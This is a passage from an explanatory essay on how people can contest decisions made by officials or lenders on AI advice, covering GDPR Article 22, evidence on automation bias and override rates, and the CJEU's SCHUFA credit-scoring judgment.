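# Contesting human decisions shaped by AI advice

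## What is being contested, and why human decisions fall outside most rights

Public bodies, banks, employers and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help their staff decide individual cases. These systems produce AI advice, which is a score, ranking, classification, draft or recommendation that a person uses to decide a case. That person makes the decision, and it is issued in a human's name. The affected person, whose rights or interests the decision concerns, may think the decision is wrong and want to contest it. Contesting a decision means getting someone to reconsider it in light of one's objections, not just being told about it.

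European data protection law gives people a right to contest some decisions that a machine makes alone. It gives them much less protection when an official or a lender decides on a machine's advice. In those cases, people have to rely on general law about appeals, courts and the handling of personal data. Their options depend on the country and on whether a public body or a private firm made the decision.

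### From a person alone to a machine alone

Decisions range from fully human to fully automated. In a fully human decision, an official reads the file and applies the rules without any AI system. In a fully automated one, software receives an application and issues an answer that takes effect without anyone looking at the case first. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary that draws mostly on German law, gives loans, university places, social security benefits and automatic fine notices as examples of what a system can decide this way.

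AI can play several roles between fully human and fully automated decisions. A case handler may ask a language model for general background and get no proposal about the case. Software may rank job applicants or calculate how likely an offender is to reoffend, and leave the conclusion to a person. It may propose a specific outcome, which the official can accept or reject. An official with too many files may accept every proposal without checking any of them, in which case the software is in effect deciding. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, uses the legal scholar Oliver Butler's term "augmented decision-making systems" for arrangements in which AI assists the human decision-maker without replacing them. In all these cases the decision is nominally human, meaning that it goes out in a person's name whether or not that person exercised independent judgment. The affected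 person usually cannot tell from the decision letter how AI was used in her case.

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to her city's housing office for priority on the waiting list for social housing. An AI system scores her application "low priority". A housing officer opens the file, sees the score, agrees with it after four minutes and signs a refusal. The letter carries the officer's name and does not mention the score.

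### Article 22, phrase by phrase

She might hope to use the right in Article 22 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). Paragraph 1 gives the data subject, the person whom the data concern, "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". Such processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The decision must also have "legal effects" for the person or affect them "similarly significantly".

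The meaning of "decision" is disputed. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* defines it as a choice between at least two alternatives that has an effect in the outside world, which excludes a mere recommendation. Under that definition, the housing applicant's score would be a preparatory step, and only the signed refusal would be a decision. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) interpreted the word more loosely in Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the forerunner of Article 22, arguing that calling a process "advice" does not take it outside the rule if the result has some binding effect on the organisation that produced it. The EU's Court of Justice has since accepted, in the 2023 SCHUFA credit-scoring case, that a score can itself be the decision in some circumstances.

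She should have less difficulty with "legal effects", which are effects that alter or determine a person's rights or duties. Bygrave adds that a decision can be significant even when it changes nothing, as when an employer tests a group of job applicants and hires none of them. A refusal of priority for social housing very probably has either a legal effect or a significant one.

The remaining condition, "solely", is difficult for her to meet. The Irish Data Protection Commission's public guide, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes automated processing as processing "carried out without human intervention". Anyone who reads it after receiving a letter signed by an officer will reasonably conclude that Article 22 does not apply to them. Lawyers read the word more broadly. Bygrave pointed out that people write the programs, so a strictly literal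 "solely" would cover nothing. The word has to cover cases in which nobody exercises real influence on the outcome, including those where an organisation formally attributes the decision to a person who never assessed the machine's result. The UK has now put a version of this reading into statute. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, inserted by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. How much involvement is meaningful is a hard question, with its own guidance and case law. For the housing applicant, the answer depends on what the officer did in those four minutes.

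It turns on that because the rest of Article 22 hangs from paragraph 1. Paragraph 2 lifts the restriction in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person (point a);
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards (point b);
- the person has given explicit consent (point c).

Paragraph 3 then lists what the organisation must provide in return. "In the cases referred to in points (a) and (c) of paragraph 2", the person has at least "the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller" (the organisation responsible for the data), to "express his or her point of view" and to "contest the decision".

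So the right to contest is a condition for allowing a solely automated decision to stand. If the housing officer did review the case properly, paragraph 1 never applied, the housing office needed no exception under paragraph 2, and paragraph 3 does not apply either. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes the right to human intervention as "without object" in this situation, because the review has already taken place. The applicant also has no right under Article 22 to be heard or to contest the decision. Yet the officer's review may have involved neither, since a person can read a file carefully without asking the applicant what is missing from it.

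People who deal with public bodies face a further gap, because the opening words of paragraph 3 omit point (b). Where a statute authorises a fully automated decision, the safeguards are whatever "suitable measures" that statute contains, and the GDPR does not automatically add the three listed rights. The UK version is wider. As Huq describes it, Article 22C has since 5 February 2026 required safeguards for all significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a right to contest. Like the GDPR rights, these safeguards do not apply where human involvement is meaningful, even if AI materially influenced the outcome.

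The housing applicant loses fairly little when the decision about her does not count as "solely" automated. On the reading in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the right to contest in paragraph 3 would entitle her to a serious reassessment by a person, who must consider what she says but may still confirm the result. The GDPR also contains no general duty to give reasons, although Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a right to an explanation for some decisions that rest on high-risk systems. The loss still matters, because a second look by someone who has heard her side is often what a refused applicant most needs.

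The EU is reforming Article 22, but the proposals so far keep the word "solely". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to digital law, the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the package would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a conditional permission. In May, a compromise draft from the Council of the EU (2026), where the member states negotiate, restored the wording of a right not to be subject to such decisions. It kept "solely" and the three safeguards, and added that a firm may rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. In *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, White (2026) reported that talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until Parliament has a position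 too. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to have one in February. The 2016 wording remains the law until the institutions agree, and none of these proposals would help someone whose refusal was actually decided by a human.

### Why the line runs where it does

The idea predates the GDPR. Bygrave traces it to French data protection legislation of 1978, from which it passed into the 1995 Directive. The Commission gave two reasons for the rule while drafting that Directive. In 1990 it argued that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they cannot do so when an institution bases its decision only on their "data shadow". In its amended proposal of 1992, it argued that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a computer's output, because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and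 so abdicate responsibility.

That second worry, that people will defer to a machine's result, describes the housing officer rather well. Yet the rule that came out of it expressly covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The structure of Article 22 suggests why. The first remedy in paragraph 3 is human intervention, and if the remedy for a machine's decision is to involve a person, a decision that a person has already made seems to need no remedy. The drafters considered the human decision-maker a sufficient safeguard, or at least wrote a rule that makes sense only on that assumption.

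Two other considerations support limiting these rights to solely automated decisions. First, officials were making bad decisions long before computers, and many legal systems already had ways to challenge them, which is why Bygrave expected the 1995 rule to matter more against private organisations. Second, almost every office decision now passes through software, so a right that arose whenever a computer had contributed something would cover nearly all of them. A legislator who drops "solely" has to replace it with another test, and "materially influenced" or "substantially relied on" would bring disputes of their own.

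The assumption that human involvement is a safeguard is weak. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reviews the usual justifications for the right, from more accurate decisions to the protection of dignity, and concludes that the right has failed on all of them. Adam-Prassl would replace the generalised right to a human in the loop with human involvement before and after the decision and in overseeing it, along with better means of contesting the result. Experiments can test how far people correct the advice they get, and the results bear directly on whether the line between automated and human decisions is defensible.

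A more common complaint is that organisations can too easily avoid the "solely automated" category. Ljungholm (2026) argues that a decision leaves it as soon as the organisation using the system puts a person into the process. A signature is then enough, whatever the person did before signing. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a LOTI report for London councils, notes that human review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated and is also a task that data protection law imposes. Adding a reviewer may therefore improve an organisation's decisions, but it may also take them out of the stricter regime for solely automated decisions. This gives the organisation an incentive to add a reviewer and to keep the review quick, since a quick review takes less effort.

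The complaint overstates the law. LOTI tells councils that review must be more than a token gesture, and a purely formal confirmation would not count under either Bygrave's reading or the German commentary. But the complaint describes the affected person's position well. The applicant receives the same letter whether the officer was careful or careless. The housing office holds the evidence that would show the difference: how long the file was open, what else the officer read, and how often that officer departs from the score. The applicant does not know that there was a score, so she is unlikely to ask whether anyone questioned it.

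### Four ways to challenge the decision

A person whose case falls outside Article 22 still has other routes to contest the decision. These differ in who reviews the case and what the reviewer can change.

In an internal reconsideration, the same organisation looks at the decision again, ideally through a different member of staff. This is usually the quickest and cheapest route, and it can reverse the outcome, so the housing office could grant the priority it refused. Article 22(3) guarantees a version of it for some automated decisions. Elsewhere it depends on other legislation or on the organisation's own policy. However, the second officer may see the same "low priority" score and be just as inclined to agree with it, and nobody outside the organisation checks the decision.

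An appeal on the merits goes to a separate body, often a tribunal, which decides whether the original decision was right. It can typically hear new evidence and replace the original decision with its own. This would be the strongest route for the housing applicant, since she could win by showing that her circumstances deserve priority, without proving anything about the AI system or the four minutes the officer spent on her case. But an appeal exists only where legislation has created one. Bygrave noted that some countries provide broad rights of appeal against government bodies but none against private organisations.

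Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a public body acted lawfully, and the court does not usually decide the merits afresh. The applicant would have to show a legal fault in how the housing office reached its decision, for example that it breached its duty to inquire by not taking reasonable steps to get the information it needed. That is a demanding standard in English law. As Huq summarises the cases, it is mainly for the authority to judge what inquiries to make, and a court will not intervene just because more of them would have been sensible. It intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. If the applicant wins, the court will normally set the refusal aside and send the case back. The housing office can then refuse her again, provided it does so lawfully.

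A complaint to a data protection regulator, under Article 77 of the GDPR, is about the handling of personal data, so it does not depend on whether the decision was "solely" automated. The duties to keep data accurate and process them fairly cover the score even when a person made the decision, and Article 21 separately allows people to object, in some circumstances, to profiling that merely prepares a decision. A regulator can order an organisation to correct data or stop a kind of processing, and it can impose fines. These measures may change how the system treats thousands of later applicants, but the regulator has no power to allocate housing to this one. At best, a finding in her favour gives the housing office a reason to reopen her file. In the UK, the step before going to the regulator is now more formal. Organisations must acknowledge a data protection complaint within 30 days and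 resolve it without undue delay, according to the National Law Review, and the business guide *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025: data protection and privacy changes* dates the duty from 19 June 2026.

If a private bank had refused the same woman a loan in the same way, with a score and an employee's quick signature, she would generally have no merits appeal or judicial review. She could ask the bank to reconsider, which it might have no duty to do, or complain about its use of her data. She could also try to show that the signature was only a formality and that the decision was therefore solely automated.

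## How advice from an AI system changes what a person decides

In 1992, the European Commission worried that people would defer to a computer's output. Researchers have tested versions of this prediction for decades under the name automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information should have led to a different choice. They first described it in cockpit crews. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes two kinds of mistake that result. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and a commission error when they follow wrong advice. A housing officer who refuses priority because of a mistaken "low priority" score makes a commission error.

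### Machine advice compared with human advice

In 2012 Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 papers and, according to Kazim and Tomlinson, found automation bias fairly consistently across fields. Most research at that time came from aviation, health care and the military, where people work all day with equipment that is usually right. Hardly anyone had studied officials deciding applications.

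In a later experiment, reported in the clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The drop was smaller for very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was fictitious, and few hospitals would keep using a real one that was wrong in 30% of cases. The experiment also compared only right and wrong advice from a supposed machine, so it cannot show whether the radiologists would have followed a colleague just as readily.

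Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared advice from algorithms with advice from people. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands between February 2020 and February 2021, with 2,854 participants. As Kazim and Tomlinson describe the design, each participant played a school board member deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. The participant received a written evaluation from a human resources officer and a number predicting how well the teacher would perform. The researchers told one group that an algorithm had produced the number and the other that a person had.

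If people defer to machines as such, the algorithm group should have followed the number more often than the human expert group. It did not in any of the three experiments. The civil servants in the last experiment followed the number less often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc connected this with a scandal then in the news, in which the Dutch tax authority had selected childcare benefit claimants for scrutiny with an algorithm that took account of nationality.

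These experiments cannot show how people would have decided without advice, because every participant received a prediction and only its source varied. The results are sometimes taken as good news about human oversight, but the housing applicant would take little comfort in learning that the officer would have deferred just as easily to a colleague's score.

The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The teacher with the lowest predicted performance had a traditionally Moroccan name for some participants and a traditionally Dutch one for others. Participants were significantly more likely to rely on the low prediction when the name was Moroccan, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern,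 perhaps because the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

Alex Albright found related evidence in real cases from Kentucky, where a reform gave judges a recommended bail decision based on a risk score. Judges overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. An average rate of following the advice can therefore hide that one group gets the benefit of favourable recommendations while the other mostly gets the unfavourable ones.

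### Field trials with judges and admissions officers

The best evidence on how advice affects real decisions comes from American bail hearings. Many US courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that turns a person's age and criminal history into scores for the risk of missing a court date or committing a new crime. A second step converts the scores into a recommendation. The judge may release the person on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or require a cash deposit.

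In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. This effectively assigned cases at random, so any systematic difference between the two groups comes from the printout. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first 1,891 cases and found that the printout had little overall effect. Judges gave signature bonds in 705 of 943 cases without the printout and in 705 of 948 cases with it.

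The totals hide opposite effects. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, split a slightly updated version of the same data by the tool's recommendation. Where it recommended cash bail, judges imposed it in 149 of 344 cases (43%) without seeing the recommendation and in 173 of 335 (52%) after seeing it. Where it recommended a signature bond, the printout reduced the use of cash bail from 15% to 11%. Some arrestees got a harsher decision because of the printout and roughly as many got a milder one, so the overall bail rate barely changed.

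*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, confirmed that decisions shifted modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 58% received a signature bond when the tool was hidden and 45% when it was available. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the printout, so their arguments may have caused part of the shift. The changed decisions brought no measurable benefit. In the group with the tool, 28% of people went on to new criminal activity, against 27% in the group without it. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the scores separated high from low risk poorly and that bail deterred hardly anyone.

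A larger trial in Utah resembles the housing office more closely, because the judges decided on paper, without holding a hearing or hearing from the defendant. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,855 cases from the trial. The judges were much harsher than the tool. On the published figures, when the tool recommended release without cash bail, judges agreed in about 20% of cases if they could not see the recommendation and about 28% if they could. Judges who saw these recommendations still rejected about 72% of them, but the tool made a difference to the defendants in the additional 8% of cases.

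University admissions officers seem to have been harder to influence. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy that predicted an applicant's chance of admission on a scale of 1 to 10. The models disagreed about more than 70% of applicants, and the researchers chose at random which model's score the officer saw. Seeing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart. The officers had essays, references and an established practice of weighing the whole application, and the university used the score as a rough guide with no cut-off. Every officer saw a score, so the experiment measures the effect of a higher or lower score but not the effect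 of having one at all.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on criminal courts and conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects and that judges do not over-rely on them. They cite frequent overrides and a study of sentencing in Virginia in which the scores' influence declined over time. Their conclusion is reasonable for the judges in those studies, but it applies less well to a housing officer, who has less time per file, often less training, and no lawyer arguing for the applicant. Frequent overrides are also weaker evidence of independence than they appear, as the earlier Utah figures suggest.

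### Advice from language models

Risk tools produce a number or a short recommendation, while a language model gives advice and reasons in fluent prose and can answer follow-up questions. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, though the studies it covers did not test this.

A trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025, tested whether training protects people from bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the design. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and were free to consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. For one randomly chosen group, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. That group scored significantly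 lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so neither the course nor the freedom to ignore the tool was enough to protect them. Because the comparison group received error-free suggestions, the trial does not show how either kind of advice compares with none.

In another experiment, people followed the model both too little and too much. *Confirmation bias* (2025) put 72 questions to each participant, who answered alone and then again after a conversation with GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than those in use in 2026. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so the participants would have done better by copying it. They could also tell good advice from bad only to some degree, and moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong. After a shift of average size, a person who started out undecided between two answers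 would give the model's answer a probability of about 69% when it was wrong and 82% when it was right.

Advice does not always change behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked to a language model or another person about how to divide a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed what they did with the money. People deciding how much of their own winnings to give away have their own views and no correct answer to find. An official who must establish the facts of a stranger's case has more reason to rely on a source that seems well informed. In a trial closer to that setting, summarised in *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a chatbot helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when it was accurate.

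### Why people follow advice too much and too little

The influence of a tool's advice depends heavily on which of its errors users see. In a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, people trusted an automated aid at first but distrusted it after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was reliable. Researchers now call this algorithm aversion. Explaining why the aid might err restored people's trust, even when the aid did not deserve it. If wrongly refused applicants do not appeal, a housing officer may never learn of the tool's errors and may go on trusting it without anyone having checked whether that trust is justified.

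Kazim and Tomlinson report that people may over-rely on a system they trust little if they have too many tasks or its output is hard to check. Having too little to do can also lead to over-reliance, because people stop paying attention. People tend to check more closely when missing a problem would have serious consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that how strong the bias is appears to depend on the task, the design of the interface and how accountable people are for the result. An office can change all of these, so a result from one office is weak evidence about another.

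People also depart from advice for good reasons, because they have information that the system lacks. Lee and colleagues describe a study of child welfare hotlines in which staff followed the tool less often when the displayed score was an incorrect estimate of the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova that found the opposite: human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Each office should therefore check whether its staff override the advice in the right cases.

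### What the override rate leaves out

To measure how much AI advice influences a decision, one has to compare what a person decided after seeing the advice with what the same person would have decided in the same case without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues write these two decisions as D(1) and D(0). Both are well defined for every case, but an observer sees only one of them. Organisations that want to show that their staff think for themselves often cite their override rate, the share of cases in which the human decides against the AI advice. This rate is easy to collect, but it measures disagreement with the tool rather than the tool's influence.

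Suppose the housing office's tool recommends refusal in 100 cases. Officers who see the recommendation refuse 95 and approve 5, so the override rate is 5%. Without the tool, officers would have refused 70 of the same 100, so the advice raised the refusal rate by 25 percentage points. If the advice never turned a refusal into an approval, the 95 refusals include all 70 that officers would have made anyway, and the advice caused the other 25, or about 26% of the 95.

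If the officers were stricter and would have refused 94 of the 100 without any tool, the override rate would still be 5%, but the advice would have caused only one of the 95 refusals. An outsider who knows only the override rate cannot tell these two offices apart.

The same calculation works for the bail trials. If p₁ is the share of people who receive the recommended decision when the advice is visible, and p₀ the share when it is hidden, the advice caused (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of those decisions.

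| Recommended decision | Without advice (p₀) | With advice (p₁) | Override rate | Share caused by the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, hypothetical office | 70% | 95% | 5% | 26% |
| Refusal, stricter hypothetical office | 94% | 95% | 5% | 1% |
| Cash bail, Dane County | 43% | 52% | 48% | 16% |
| Release without cash bail, Utah | 20% | 28% | 72% | 28% |

Utah's judges rejected most of the release recommendations they saw, yet the advice accounts for a larger share of the resulting releases than of the refusals in either hypothetical office. The real figures carry sampling error, so the 8-point difference in Dane County could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points.

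The assumption that advice pushes only one way can be wrong. An officer who distrusts the tool may read a file more carefully because the tool recommended refusal, and find a reason to approve it. If the advice led to some approvals in this way, it must have caused more than 25 refusals to produce the same totals, so 26% is a minimum. Unaided officers would have approved only 30 of the 100 applicants, so the advice cannot have caused more than 30 of the 95 refusals, which makes 32% the maximum. For the bail trials, the same reasoning gives no useful maximum, because so many people would have received the other decision without the advice.

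p₀ is hard to obtain because once every officer sees the score in every case, the office has no unaided decisions to compare. It could use refusals from before it had the tool, but the applicants, the rules or the housing supply may have changed since. Dane County's method of hiding the tool in half the cases is cheap and much more reliable. An office that has never run a similar test has little basis for claiming that its staff decide independently of the tool, whatever its override rate.

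### From ninety-five refusals to one

Suppose the housing applicant has to prove that the advice changed the decision about her. Civil courts usually ask whether a fact is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. If she can show only that she is one of the 95 people refused, the probability that she is one of the 25 refused because of the advice is 26%. Even the maximum of 32% is too low. If all 95 sued separately on these statistics, the office would win every case, although at least 25 of them lost their priority because of its tool. To get past 50% on statistics alone, she would have to show that the advice more than doubled the refusal rate, which in this example means that unaided officers would have refused 47 or fewer of the 100.

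Evidence about her own file could change the figure considerably, because advice matters most in cases that could go either way. Suppose that 60 of the 100 applicants clearly fail the allocation rules, and officers refuse them with or without the tool. Of the 40 borderline applicants, officers would refuse 10 without the advice and 35 with it. The totals are still 70 refusals without the advice and 95 with it, but the advice caused 25 of the 35 borderline refusals, or 71%, and none of the clear ones. If the applicant can show that her case was borderline, perhaps because a medical letter in the file supported priority and the rules left its weight to the officer, the probability that the advice caused her refusal is above 50%, even if she knows nothing about how the officer reasoned.

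Evidence about the officer can also help. The most direct evidence would be a provisional view that the officer recorded before seeing the score. System logs may show that the officer never opened the medical letter, and the reasons given for the refusal may repeat the factors behind the score and leave out the rest of the file. The four minutes spent on the case are more ambiguous, since officers also decide easy cases quickly. The officer may sincerely say that the answer would have been no anyway. That deserves some weight, but the officer can no more observe what would have happened without the advice than anyone else can, and is estimating it after having seen the score.

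If the score itself was wrong, for example because the system used another person's income, the applicant needs to know what the officer would have decided on seeing the correct score. The refusal rate among officers who saw no score does not show this. The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues is more relevant because it compared higher and lower scores for similar applicants. In that experiment, a better score would barely have helped. In an office where officers follow 95% of refusal recommendations, a corrected score might well have changed the result. The office could look for evidence by checking how often its officers approved similar applicants whom the tool had scored correctly.

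## When a score counts as the decision: SCHUFA and the cases after it

The housing applicant would find it hard to prove that the score changed the decision about her. A 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice may offer a way around this. It concerns SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores and supplies them to banks and other businesses. Under the judgment, a score can itself be a solely automated decision if the business receiving it relies on it heavily enough. The affected person can then use her Article 22 rights against the company that produced the score, even if an employee at another business signed the refusal.

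### The refused loan and SCHUFA's defence

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a lender had refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

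OQ complained to the data protection regulator of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The regulator rejected her complaint in 2020, and she sued. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

The Court began with the first condition of Article 22(1), that there be a "decision", a term the GDPR does not define. It noted that the article covers acts that significantly affect someone even without legal effect, and that recital 71, in the explanatory preamble, allows a decision to "include a measure". It concluded that the term is broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation.

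The Court addressed the word "solely" in a single paragraph. It treated the condition as met because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling by automated means.

The Court looked at what banks do to decide whether the effects were significant. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases", so the score significantly affects the person. Since the score played a "determining role" in the granting of credit, producing it was itself an Article 22 decision.

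Because the Court divided the question this way, it applied "solely" to whether a computer alone had produced the score. It did not need to examine whether a bank employee had considered the loan application. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment as covering banks whose staff follow the score almost every time. That is a fair inference from the Court's reasoning, but the Court made no finding about bank staff, and the act it classified was SCHUFA's.

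On policy grounds, the Court also warned that treating only the bank's refusal as a decision would create a gap in legal protection and a risk that businesses would circumvent Article 22. With the work split between two companies, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, because it would have made no automated decision. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because a lender generally does not know how the agency calculated the score.

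### What the judgment gives an affected person

Lölfing and Boardman point out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, written for clients of the law firm Bird & Bird, that someone in OQ's position gains rights against the agency itself. The agency may produce the score only under one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2). It must tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also give them the three rights in Article 22(3), including the right to contest the decision. Because the Court reads Article 22(1) as a prohibition, the agency must comply even if no one has objected.

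Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions that a statute authorises. For these, the Court drew on recital 71 and held that the required "suitable measures" include at least the same three rights. This fills much of the gap in the wording for people who deal with public bodies, provided that the decision counts as solely automated.

It was unclear whether SCHUFA could rely on any exception. The only German provision that might have provided one regulates the use of credit scores and does not mention their production. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that court to decide. If it was incompatible, SCHUFA would automatically be in breach of the prohibition.

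The rights are limited in practice because OQ can contest the score under Article 22 but not the bank's refusal. SCHUFA can correct a score, but it cannot grant a loan. If OQ persuaded the agency that an entry was wrong, she would still have to go back to the bank, and the judgment does not oblige the bank to reconsider her application.

### How strong is "strongly"?

The Court's formal answer applies where the third party "draws strongly" on the score. Elsewhere the judgment refers to a "determining role" and to refusals in "almost all cases", which are different standards. A lender can draw strongly on a score while also weighing other factors, but those factors can have little effect if the score plays a determining role. In the German version, which is the authentic one because the proceedings were in German, the contract must depend on the score *maßgeblich*, a word closer to "decisively".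 The Court did not have to choose a threshold because the Wiesbaden court's question already assumed heavy reliance.

The judgment's only evidence of reliance is how often a low score was followed by a refusal. Like an override rate, that figure does not show how many decisions the score changed. The two hypothetical housing offices compared earlier would probably both meet the "almost all cases" standard, although the advice caused many of the refusals in one and hardly any in the other. The bail tool in Dane County would fall well short of it, even though its recommendation changed the outcome for some people.

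The refusal rate among people with low scores is a crude measure, but it helps the applicant. A high rate may be enough to show that the score counts as the decision, without proof of what the officer would have done otherwise. It is unclear whether 80% would be high enough.

She still has to obtain the rate, and the Court did not say who must prove it. Claimants usually have to prove the facts they rely on, but a refused borrower cannot know how the bank treated thousands of others. Her best argument for shifting the burden is Article 5(2) of the GDPR, which requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they process data lawfully. An organisation that says Article 22 does not apply is, in effect, claiming that its processing is lawful. The Court cited Article 5(2) only when discussing national laws that authorise automated decisions, so it has not ruled on this argument.

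A credit agency would have difficulty proving how heavily a lender relies on its score, because the lender holds the figures. The agency could make lenders promise not to rely on the score too heavily, but such a promise would be little evidence of what their staff actually do.

### A tool built and used inside one organisation

The Court's answer refers to a credit agency and a third party, so a housing office that runs its own scoring tool can argue that the judgment does not apply to it. Part of the Court's reasoning supports that argument. The borrower's problem was that one company understood the score while another made the decision. A housing office that produces the score and makes the decision could explain both.

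However, the broad reading of "decision" does not depend on how many organisations are involved. If a score that nearly always settles the outcome is a decision when a bank buys it, there seems to be little reason to treat it differently when the bank builds the score itself. A rule limited to scores from outside suppliers would also encourage lenders to move their scoring in-house.

An Austrian court took the second view. The country's public employment service, the AMS, planned a system that estimated each jobseeker's chances of finding work from data such as age, gender, education and employment history. It sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects, and the group influenced the support they were offered. Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020, but the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban later that year, partly because an adviser would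 make the final decision.

In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside. It held that calculating a jobseeker's prospects could itself be an automated decision if the result decisively guided what the adviser did, and it sent the case back for findings on that point. The employment service would have used the scores itself, so its position was much closer to the housing office's than SCHUFA's was. The ruling does not bind courts in other member states, and the outcome still depends on how advisers behave in practice. In Germany, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, also read the SCHUFA judgment broadly soon after it was issued, giving AI tools that pre-sort job applications as one example.

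How thorough an adviser's review must be before the score loses its decisive role is a separate question, which the SCHUFA judgment barely touches.

### Whether the Court stretched the text

The first objection to the judgment concerns the wording of Article 22. The phrase "based solely on automated processing" suggests that the processing comes first and the decision follows from it, but the Court treats the output of the processing as the decision itself. According to the National Law Review's summary, SCHUFA argued that any harm to the borrower came from the lender's independent decision. Many lawyers would have agreed before 2023. The German commentary's definition of a decision excludes mere recommendations, so a probability sent from one company to another does not qualify.

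The test also raises a fairness problem for the agency, because a company should normally be able to tell from its own conduct whether it is breaking the law. SCHUFA could calculate the same score in the same way for two banks, yet be making a prohibited decision for the bank that always follows scores and only supplying information to the bank that seldom does.

The narrow reading, however, would make Article 22 very easy to avoid. A lender that wanted to automate its refusals could buy scores from a separate company and have an employee confirm them. The scoring company would say that it decides nothing, as SCHUFA told OQ, and the lender would say that a person decided. The Court also anticipated the objection that it should instead treat a refusal that automatically follows a score as the bank's own automated decision. Even if Article 22 covered that refusal, the bank could not explain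 a score it had not made.

The evasion argument is a persuasive explanation of Article 22's purpose, and the drafters' worry about people deferring to computers supports it. It is less persuasive as a reading of the word "decision", and it gives agencies duties that depend on facts they may not know. A legislator could have provided the same protection more clearly by regulating scores that third parties rely on, but the EU did not do this in the GDPR, so the Court had to work with the existing text.

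### The explanation that comes with Article 22

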